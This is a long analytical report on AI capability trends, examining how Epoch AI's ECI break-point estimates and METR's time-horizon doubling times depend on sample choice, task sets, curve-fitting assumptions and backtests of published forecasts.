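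Even these figures may overstate the evidence for a break. AIC and BIC count the break date as one fitted number, but the search tries thousands of dates and picks the one where random errors look most like a bend. Ho and colleagues ran a similar search on simulated data in which progress never sped up. The search falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. On the real data, their search also found a break in April 2024, with growth 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just short of the doubling they required for a detection. They recommend treating such a result as a reason to investigate further.

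Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges do account for some of the effect of model choice. Each round of its bootstrap drew 149 models at random, with repeats, and then worked out the record-setters afresh. A round of this kind leaves out about 37% of the models. If it leaves out the original GPT-4, with its score of 125.8, the best 2023 score is at most the 121.9 of GPT-4's June update. The resulting 90% ranges are wide:

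| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break | 6 points a year | 11 points a year |
| Growth after the break | 13 points a year | 18 points a year |
| Speed-up | 1.3-fold | 3.1-fold |
| Break date | 17 March 2023 | 19 August 2024 |

The ranges for the two growth rates don't overlap, which is good evidence that recent growth was faster. The break date is much less certain, with a range of 17 months. The bootstrap can't include models that nobody tested, and it keeps the model dates and the overall window fixed.

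### A bend or a jump?

The dates don't fit the obvious explanation for a speed-up in 2024, which is the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, more than three weeks after the end of the 90% range for the date of the break.

A later analysis by Epoch AI, using data from September 2026, fits one line to record-setting reasoning models and another to record-setting non-reasoning models. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6. The lines don't have to meet, and on 12 September 2024 the reasoning line is already 4.7 points higher.

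Joined lines can't represent a jump like this. Suppose that growth runs at b₁ until some date, then jumps by J points and continues at a faster rate, b₂. Extended backwards, the later line crosses the earlier one

J / (b₂ − b₁)

years before the jump. For Epoch AI's two lines, this is 4.7 / (14.2 − 6.4), or about 0.6 years, which puts the crossing in early February 2024. If the lines have to join, the fit tends to place the bend somewhere between the crossing and the jump. A sudden jump in September can therefore look like a change of pace that began in spring.

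A new calculation using data from Epoch AI's earlier table shows how well each account fits the record-setting models. The last two rows include a jump on 12 September 2024, with its date counted as a fitted parameter. AIC values are comparable only within a column.

| Shape | AIC, 17 models since December 2021 | AIC, 13 models since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 48.8 | 34.3 |
| Two joined lines | 43.6 | 17.2 |
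| A jump, same slope throughout | 46.2 | 32.2 |
| A jump and a new slope | 45.0 | 19.2 |

In both columns, the joined lines fit better than "a jump and a new slope" by only about two points or less, which is too little to choose between them. With all 17 models, a jump of seven points with no lasting change in slope fits only a little worse. With the 13 models since GPT-4, it fits much worse, so the shorter series gives much stronger evidence that the slope changed.

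The size of the speed-up depends even more on the sample. If the fit allows a jump, growth rises from 8.3 to 13.5 points a year in the longer series, a 1.6-fold increase. In the shorter series it rises from 3.1 to 13.5, a 4.3-fold increase. Epoch AI reports that leaving out the models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions. Growth still speeds up without those models, but the estimated size of the speed-up changes substantially.

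The shorter series also doesn't show when any bend occurred. No model set an ECI record between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, so joined lines fit equally well with a bend anywhere between those dates.

### Which models belong to the new trend?

Splitting models into reasoning and non-reasoning avoids the search for a break date, but it requires deciding which models belong on which line. Epoch AI counts every model up to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as non-reasoning, except for seven it lists by name, and every later model as reasoning. This misplaces a few models, such as GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering. Misplacing GPT-4.1 is harmless because it scored too low to set a record on either line.

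GPT-4 affects the estimates much more. It is the first of the ten non-reasoning record-setters, and the second came almost a year later but scored only 0.3 points higher. Removing GPT-4 raises the estimated improvement rate for non-reasoning models from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year. Reasoning models then improve only 1.3 times as fast as non-reasoning ones, compared with 2.2 times when the fit includes GPT-4. Non-reasoning models were therefore improving quickly from early 2024, which fits a speed-up that began before o1-preview.

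The time-horizon data also don't clearly separate reasoning models from non-reasoning ones. In the TH1 table, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, had a horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview, a reasoning model released six weeks earlier. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strong coding results had led people to suspect that Anthropic trained it with reinforcement learning. If the new trend came from that training rather than from writing out long chains of reasoning, it could start with the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024.

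Epoch AI acknowledges that its labels don't divide models cleanly. Within a few months, developers began using more computing power to answer each question, relied more on reinforcement learning and released models that wrote out their reasoning. Comparing the labeled groups can't separate the effects of these changes.

In *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, the sample also affected how strong the evidence looked that reasoning models caused the speed-up. The post first fitted joined lines to METR's record-setting models and found a break in February or March 2024. The author leaned towards reasoning models as the cause, although o1-preview came out months later and several models without built-in reasoning were already on the faster trend. When a commenter doubted the date, the author refitted the lines many times, leaving out a random fifth of the points each time, and the middle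 90% of the break dates ran from the start of 2023 to May 2024. The author then fitted separate lines to models with and without built-in reasoning, this time including models that had not set records, and took the result as good evidence that reasoning was responsible, while noting that heavier use of reinforcement learning might have begun at the same time.

### Testing eight curves on later models

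Epoch AI's April 2026 study used a stricter test, checking how well each curve predicted models that were not in the fit. It covered four measures:

- The ECI.
- The logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, using the TH1.1 tasks.
- An index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks.
- An index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

The eight candidate curves ranged from a single straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. Between them were the reasoning split, a line with one possible break, and four curves that steepen steadily: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law and an exponential. The time-horizon data are already logarithms, so an exponential curve fitted to them means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

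Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its errors on later models, then added one more observation to the fit and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. This is fairer than judging them by goodness of fit, because a flexible curve that follows the noise in old data will usually predict new data badly.

Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index. This broad result held for all four ways of preparing the data, from record-setters to daily interpolation. Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the three measures. In that fit, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several of the steepening curves predicted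 about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

The split also benefited from hindsight. Epoch AI proposed it after seeing that reasoning models did well, and the analysis sorts later models into the right group before predicting their scores. A forecaster in early 2024 would not have known that a second group was coming.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and gives them no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect, so the result is weak evidence that growth stayed steady. It still raises the possibility that the speed-up was limited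 to certain kinds of task.

### Has growth kept accelerating?

A speed-up in 2024 doesn't mean that growth has continued to speed up since. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a re-analysis of the TH1.1 results, tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed:

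| Shape | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |

The curve that levels off almost never reached either threshold. The analysis also included a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data provided no information about that date.

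These results depend on where the series starts. Someone from METR replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the curves probably wouldn't fit the earlier models well. The analyst then added the older models and found a visible bend that no single smooth curve fit well, although the four shapes still scored about the same. They hadn't fitted a line with a break. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the trend since 2019 became slightly less straight with the new scores, although the average doubling time stayed at 196 days.

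Another forum post, *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations*, found that a quadratic fitted METR's record-setters much better than a straight line. Both results can be right. A series that includes the slow growth of 2023 has a bend in it, which a quadratic follows better than a straight line does. If most of the models are later ones, there may be little or no bend, and a straight line fits nearly as well. Fitting a quadratic to the longer series also assumes that growth will keep accelerating, which one past acceleration doesn't establish. Epoch AI calls the single breakpoint a simplification and notes that real accelerations might be more gradual.

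### Why agreement between the measures is weaker than it looks

Epoch AI treats the time-horizon data as support for its ECI result because those data show a 40% speed-up in October 2024. Two measures with different methods are more convincing than one only if their errors are independent, and there are several reasons to doubt that here.

The mix of benchmarks behind the ECI changed at almost the same time as the trend. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list, 22 in all, came out after 8 April 2024. Only one, the science test GPQA Diamond, came out in the 17 months before that date. Many of the new benchmarks test coding, mathematics or long tasks, which reasoning models are good at. The ECI formula gives each benchmark its own difficulty and slope but uses the same S-shaped curve for all of them. If the newer benchmarks follow a different curve, the scale could stretch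 just as the new models arrive, making steady progress look like a speed-up.

METR's series also combines different kinds of test, from single-step tasks to long programming problems. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, the trend's slope could change where the series moves from one kind of task to the other. The mathematics index and the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used are not independent either, since both include FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME.

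Correcting one known fault in the time horizons would instead strengthen the case for a speed-up, but move its date later. In the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, small gains in ability look like large gains in minutes. The record time horizon stayed within that range from GPT-4 in March 2023 until o1 in December 2024. Correcting for this would make growth in ability before 2025 look slower, and the later growth, above 30 minutes, look faster by comparison.

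All three measures that show acceleration also rely on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI points out that laboratories have targeted these fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers automatically. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not find any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are weaker at judgment than at coding, but measuring how fast their judgment is improving would require older models' scores on the same tasks.

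### The recent rate holds up better than the break

The following table compares the fits. The first and fourth rows are Epoch AI's, and the others are new calculations. The TH1 rates are doubling times.

| Data and type of fit | Change | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI since 2021, joined lines | April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.9-fold |
| ECI since 2021, with a jump | September 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 13.5 points a year | 1.6-fold |
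| ECI since GPT-4, with a jump | September 2024 | 3.1 points a year | 13.5 points a year | 4.3-fold |
| ECI, reasoning split | September 2024 | 6.4 points a year | 14.2 points a year | 2.2-fold |
| TH1 since 2019, joined lines, Epoch AI's dates | October 2024 | 199 days | 139 days | 1.4-fold |
| TH1 since 2019, joined lines, METR's dates | May 2024 | 225 days | 135 days | 1.7-fold |
| TH1 since GPT-4, reasoning split | September 2024 | 237 days | 136 days | 1.7-fold |

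The recent rate barely depends on the sample. It stays between 13.5 and 15.5 points a year on the ECI, and the doubling time for time horizons stays between 135 and 139 days. The reasoning split for the ECI includes models up to June 2026, so the faster rate isn't limited to 2025.

The earlier rate varies much more than the later one, and this variation accounts for most of the disagreement about the size of the speed-up. The earlier rate is estimated from a handful of models with long gaps between them, so adding or removing one can change it a lot.

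The estimated break date is just as fragile. The two joined-line fits to TH1 use the same scores, but switching from Epoch AI's release dates to METR's moves the break from October to May 2024, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o set records only under METR's dates. *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations* puts the break in March for the 50% horizon and in April for the 80% horizon. These dates vary too much to show whether reasoning models caused the speed-up.

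The shape of the change is uncertain too, because a jump appears in some measures but not others. The ECI reasoning split has a jump of almost five points. The TH1 split has essentially none, since both its lines give a horizon of about 24 minutes on the day o1-preview came out. However, Epoch AI found a jump in its April 2026 study, which used the newer TH1.1 scores.

The recent pace may also not be new. The highest ECI score rose from 109.0 with Google's GLaM in December 2021 to 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023. That is 13.4 points a year, about as fast as since September 2024. This is weak evidence because GLaM's uncertainty interval is 27 points wide, but time horizons show a similar burst, doubling about every 115 days between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by METR's dates. The faster growth in 2024 may therefore have been partly a recovery from a slow year that followed an unusually large advance.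 An analyst who starts the series with GPT-4 will miss that advance and see only the recovery.

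## How large are these effects beside other sources of uncertainty?

Most known errors in METR's scores change the doubling time less than the choice of start date, which alone moves it from 196 days to 89. These errors can still be large. For example, counting failed human attempts can raise a model's horizon by nearly half. But a growth rate depends on the differences between models, so an error changes it only if it affects early and late models differently. The choice of tasks affects them differently, and the human times that METR assigns to the longest tasks might too.

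### Level and slope

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. If the error grows with capability, so that the measured horizon is proportional to h^(1+γ), where h is the true horizon, then the measured slope is 1 + γ times the true slope, and the measured doubling time is the true one divided by 1 + γ.

The TH1 record rose by about 5.7 doublings from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. If one of those doublings came from a growing overestimate of how long the harder tasks take people, the true doubling time would be about 209 days instead of 173. In the series that goes back to GPT-2, which has 13 doublings, the same error would only lengthen the doubling time from 188 days to about 204.

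METR (2026) makes a similar point in a January note on the limits of its measure. Its tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length would have little effect on the long-run trend. METR adds that nobody has timed most of the longer tasks, and that misjudging their lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. It also argues that the slope is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. In the TH1 record series, those two values give doubling times of about 172 and 193 days, which is a noticeable difference but modest for a sixfold change in one score.

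Some differences in level are very large. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but grew at similar rates. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. A tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, correcting it would move a forecast by about 13 months without changing the growth rate.

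The measured growth rate can depend on the field. Doubling times ranged from two to six months among METR's software and reasoning benchmarks, but the doubling time for self-driving was about 20 months (0.6 doublings a year).

Changing the definition of the horizon can have an even bigger effect. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human participants. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

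People also fail more often on longer tasks, so the new horizon is the point where two falling curves cross. If the model's curve has steepness β and the human curve has steepness β_H, and both stay fixed, each doubling of the 50% horizon moves the crossing by

β / (β − β_H) doublings

When the curves are nearly parallel, a small improvement moves the point where they cross a long way. A human curve 72% as steep as the model's would be enough to reduce the estimate from 6.8 months to 1.9. Both figures can therefore be right, but a small error in β_H changes the faster one a great deal, so it depends heavily on how well METR's data describe human failures.

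### What the new task set changed

The move from TH1 to TH1.1 steepened the trend. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, which took the total from 170 to 228. The horizons of the two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

The number of models with estimates also fell, from 33 to 14, so METR's comparison mixes the effect of new scores with that of a new list. METR's table of changes has both scores for seven models, which makes it possible to hold the list fixed:

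| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| **Doubling time** | **174 days** | **138 days** |

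The doubling times are new calculations. With the list fixed, the doubling time falls by 36 days, about the same as in METR's comparison, so the new scores seem to explain nearly all of the change and the shorter list very little.

METR also replaced Vivaria, the software that ran its tests, with Inspect, a widely used program from the UK AI Security Institute. It tested five models with both programs on the old tasks. Using METR's release dates, the doubling time across these models is 122 days with Vivaria and 105 with Inspect. About four-fifths of that gap comes from GPT-4o, which was released well before the other four and whose time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Some of the drop may be chance, although METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. On the new tasks, three models scored almost the same with either program, and METR thinks the switch explains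 only a small share of the overall change.

The TH1.1 estimate of 131 days lies just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. This offers limited reassurance, because the interval shows how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas METR kept 155 of the 170 old ones, some in revised form. A shift this large suggests that the new tasks differ in kind from the old ones. METR believes that they probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

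### Why the highest score is the least certain

Estimating a model's 50% horizon requires tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. TH1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none longer than 30 hours, so it provides little data above a 12-hour horizon. An estimate near that length then depends on the assumed shape of the success curve, and even on the model's results on very short tasks.

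METR showed in its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions that better results can lower a model's estimated horizon. It changed the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then the highest-scoring model, so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the horizon.

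Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure also mistakenly included a penalty on steepness (regularization), which flattened the curves. The penalty tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made growth look too fast. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR's January doubling times, including the 131 and 89 days for TH1.1, predate the correction and are probably slightly too short.

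The note reports effects on horizons, not on the doubling time, but the TH1 record series allows a rough conversion. Cutting only the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the last model in the series, by 20% would raise the doubling time from 173 days to 176. If the cut instead grew steadily from zero for GPT-4 to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time would rise to 183 days.

METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the success curve. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, which corresponds to a doubling time of 179 days if only the last model's horizon changes and 194 days if the effect builds up steadily. The version that best predicted results on held-out groups of tasks used the same steepness for every model. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* says the exponential pattern doesn't depend on the logistic curve, because many other curves produce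 it too.

Using only private tasks cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to about seven hours. Cutting the last score in the TH1 record series by the same percentage lengthens the doubling time by only a week, from 173 days to 180. When the trend is fitted only to the 2025 record-setters, the same cut lengthens the doubling time from 150 days to about 192. An error in one score can therefore change the estimate much more in a short series than in a long one, which is another disadvantage of starting the series late.

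### The human times

METR's task lengths are noisy. METR estimates that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Tasks whose lengths METR has overestimated are more likely to appear among the longest, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models most.

To estimate the effect of noise in the task lengths, METR added more noise, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. The results suggest that correcting for the noise would lower frontier horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. Models before Claude Opus 4.5 were hardly affected. Lowering only that model's horizon by 30% gives a doubling time of 178 days in the TH1 record series, and lowering it by 60% gives 186 days.

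Most of METR's alternatives lower recent horizons, so their effects partly add up instead of cancelling. When the noise adjustment is applied and only private tasks are used, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the original estimate. But an equal cut to the last score in the TH1 record series would lengthen the series' doubling time only to about 185 days.

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis of the whole trend allowed for disagreement between people, tasks that few people attempted and tasks that nobody completed. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

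These results are consistent because most of the changes were similar for all models. Even if the 28% increase applied to GPT-4 and the 47% increase to Claude Opus 4.5, with a steady rise in between, the doubling time would shorten only from 173 to about 167 days. The horizons' intervals were already very wide, and allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened them by only 14%.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, a bias that might change the slope. Those engineers would have finished the hard tasks sooner than the people who did the easy tasks would have, making the hard tasks look too short and growth look too slow. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

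The longest tasks remain the weakest part of the scale. METR had human times for six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1 and for five of 31 in TH1.1, and researchers estimated the rest. The larger set narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, but that interval doesn't account for errors in the estimates. An error shared across them would mainly affect the newest models.

### Does human time measure difficulty?

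Even perfectly accurate human times might be an uneven scale of difficulty for AI, because tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes seem about equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found this in October 2026 by fitting a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, to the results of 26 models on the 228 TH1.1 tasks.

The flexible version predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than a straight line did by all 12 measures. It changed the estimates most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. The two versions gave nearly the same estimates for the strongest models.

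This could affect the growth rate, because the weaker group includes the two 2023 versions of GPT-4, which have the most leverage on the trend since 2023. For example, raising both models' TH1 horizons by half a doubling would lengthen the doubling time from 173 days to 190, and lowering them by the same amount would shorten it to 158. Nguyen and Fithian did not calculate a new doubling time.

Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of the models' underlying ability closely match METR's trend after rescaling, but this can't confirm the rate. They chose the scale that brought the abilities as close as possible to METR's horizons, so the average slope was bound to be similar. They also warn that tasks longer than those in TH1.1 could contain another flat or steep stretch, which a straight-line fit would not reveal.

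Repeated attempts at the same task add less information than independent attempts would. If attempts were independent, the standard method would predict that a model always succeeds or always fails on about 60% of tasks, but the actual share was 83%. Evaluators who want a more certain trend therefore gain more from adding new tasks than from repeating the same ones.

### Ranking the sources

The table ranks each source by the ratio of the longest doubling time to the shortest. The differences in the top two rows come from changing what the horizon means or which field it covers, so they are not errors. The order is approximate because the row for the random choice of tasks gives a 95% interval, while most others compare particular alternatives. Rows that start from 173 days use the TH1 record series and show the largest effect calculated above.

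| Source of uncertainty | Doubling times | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the horizon (50% success or human reliability) | 1.9 or 6.8 months | 3.6 |
| Field, among software and reasoning benchmarks | 2 to 6 months | 3.0 |
| **Start date** (2019, 2023 or 2024, TH1.1) | 89 to 196 days | 2.2 |
| Random choice of tasks (TH1 since 2023) | 129 to 211 days | 1.6 |
| **Rule for which models count** | 143 to 181 days | 1.27 |
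| Change of task set, same seven models | 138 or 174 days | 1.26 |
| **GPT-4's date** (release or end of training) | 173 or 203 days | 1.17 |
| Shape of the success curve | 173 to 194 days | 1.12 |
| Uncertainty in human times | Changes of less than 10% | Under 1.1 |
| Noise in task lengths, last model only | 173 to 186 days | 1.08 |
| Regularization mistake | 173 to 183 days | 1.06 |
| Private tasks only, last model only | 173 or 180 days | 1.04 |
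| Uneven conversion of human time into difficulty | Never measured | Unknown |
| Shared mistake in the lengths of the longest tasks | Never measured | Unknown |
| Stronger engineers on harder tasks | Never measured | Unknown |

Bold marks choices about models and their dates.

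## Which choices have predicted later models best?

In 2025 and 2026, trends fitted to recent models predicted later ones better than the trend since 2019 did. In a backtest from late 2025, METR's trend since 2024 missed four later measurements by an average of 0.2 doublings, compared with 0.5 for its trend since 2023 and 0.8 for its trend since 2019. But the trend since 2019 would have done better in 2024, and a trend fitted only to the six months up to February 2026 had proved far too fast by September.

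### How much a test can settle

A straight line fits most samples reasonably well, so a good fit doesn't show which sample to trust. A backtest, which checks a fit against later models, is more informative. Epoch AI used this method to check curves, and it works just as well for comparing choices of models, as long as each fit uses only what people knew on some past date.

The miss can be measured in doublings, as log2(measured horizon / predicted horizon). Two trends with doubling times T₁ and T₂ that start from the same point are

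t × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)

doublings apart after t days. METR's January estimates for models since 2024 and since 2019, 88.6 and 196.5 days, are one doubling apart after 161 days. The fastest and slowest inclusion rules for the TH1 table, 143 and 181 days, take 681 days to get that far apart. The interval for a single model's horizon often spans two doublings or more, so a year of new models can help an analyst choose a start date but says little about which inclusion rule is best.

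### The long trend was too slow for 2025

When Kwa and colleagues published their seven-month doubling time in March 2025, they noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, describes the faster rate as speculative at the time because it rested on only six data points. Extending both rates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a TH1 horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025, gives these predictions:

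| Model | Seven-month doubling | Three- to five-month doubling | Measured on TH1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 66 minutes | 71–83 minutes | 94 minutes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 95 minutes | 118–195 minutes | 137 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 136 minutes | 194–448 minutes | 289 minutes |

The seven-month trend's predictions were too low every time, and the measurement for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than double the prediction. The faster range was also too low for o3 but included the other two measurements. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is so wide, though, that that model's measurement alone doesn't rule out the seven-month trend.

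In August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 came out, Greenblatt forecast that time horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years. At that rate, they would reach two weeks of work around the start of 2028. The doubling time had been 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. He didn't use the 2025 rate partly because it could reflect a one-time gain from o3, with growth near its historical average since then.

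The forecast of a 170-day doubling time soon proved too slow. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes, it predicts 4.8 hours for February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out with a horizon of about 12 hours. The forecast was 1.3 doublings too low, but about half of that gap comes from METR's new tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon to 214 minutes. Starting from 214 minutes, the forecast predicts 7.5 hours, and Greenblatt's 2025 doubling time of 135 days predicts 9.1 hours.

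Because of the rate he chose, Greenblatt roughly halved his probability that AI would fully automate AI research within three years. He also gave only about a 25% chance that models would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, because the length of tasks they can do would have to double every 96 days. An unusually weak or unusually strong latest model can mislead a forecaster, and a commenter asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into one release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible.

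### Two forecasts from early 2026

Cotra published a forecast on 14 January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent growth might have been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

Seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, and she found its results on individual tasks more convincing than that number. METR's set had 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, though she doubted that METR could build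 tasks to measure it.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* used a shorter window than Cotra's first forecast. It averaged METR's doubling-time estimates for 2024–2025 (about four months) and for 2025 alone (about three months) to get 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. It also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, arguing that laboratories had made quick gains by scaling up reinforcement learning from a small share of their computing power, and that these gains would shrink once the share was large. In one scenario, the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of 2026.

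The success threshold affects how surprising Opus 4.6 looks. One commenter on the post noted that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was close to a straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2. Another thought that 80% horizons had returned to their earlier, slower growth after o3. A third passed on a friend's suggestion that measurement noise had inflated the latest 50% horizons, since 50% and 80% horizons had previously grown together.

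The *AGI Progress Journal* found that Opus 4.6's time horizon was high but not extraordinary. It listed the horizon as 870 minutes (14.5 hours), probably because it used METR's figure from before the March correction. This was almost twice the 446 minutes that a trend through all its data predicted, but only 1.4 standard deviations above the trend. The horizon rose from 394 minutes for GPT-5.2 to 870 minutes for Opus 4.6 in 56 days, a doubling time of 49 days, which the newsletter took as a sign of a specific breakthrough at Anthropic.

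### METR's November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR needed longer tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. In an update published on 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues used the new TH2 set to assess public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. Newsroom America reports that METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the originals, along with tasks that were more open-ended.

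*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that cites The Information, reports that the horizon was still growing exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year. Faisal gives no start date for this rate, so it is unclear which of METR's January estimates to compare it with. If it covers models since 2023, the trend has become faster than the 131 days METR estimated in January. If it covers only models since 2024, the trend has become slower than January's estimate of 89 days. In either case, the change of tasks could account for some of the difference.

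If a working week is 40 hours, the result matches Cotra's 80th percentile from January and is 0.7 doublings above her median. That forecast stayed close to the long-run trend and was too low. The result is 1.3 doublings below the 100 hours she suggested in March, just after a surprisingly high score. Her March forecast may turn out too high, but it was for the end of December, and models newer than GPT-6 Astra may have longer horizons.

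*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* expected a slowdown. The 3.6-month doubling time doesn't show one, but a fit covering several years might not show a change that began in mid-2026. If the horizon had doubled every seven months after Opus 4.6, it would have reached about 24 hours by September, while METR's figure was about 40 hours. That gap of 0.8 doublings is much smaller than the uncertainty in Opus 4.6's score alone.

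This exponential trend is weak evidence about work that depends on judgment, where METR found models weaker than at coding. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended ones.

### A backtest from late 2025

The following backtest puts the analyst at 29 January 2026, when METR published its TH1.1 estimates. Each trend starts from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and continues at one of METR's three January rates. METR had not yet published a horizon for any of the four later models. All horizons are in hours:

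| Model and release date | Trend since 2019 | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2024 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 9.4 | About 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 8.6 | 10.8 | 15.2 | At least 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra, about 1 September 2026 | 14.4 | 23.6 | 48.1 | About 40 |
| **Average miss, in doublings** | **0.8** | **0.5** | **0.2** | |

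The trend since 2024 gave the closest predictions for all four models. Its predictions were slightly too low for the first three and slightly too high for GPT-6 Astra, while those from the other two trends were too low for all four.

An even shorter window would have predicted badly. The *AGI Progress Journal*'s six-month trend doubles every 45.5 days. Starting from 12 hours in February, it would reach about 285 hours by September, seven times the measured horizon.

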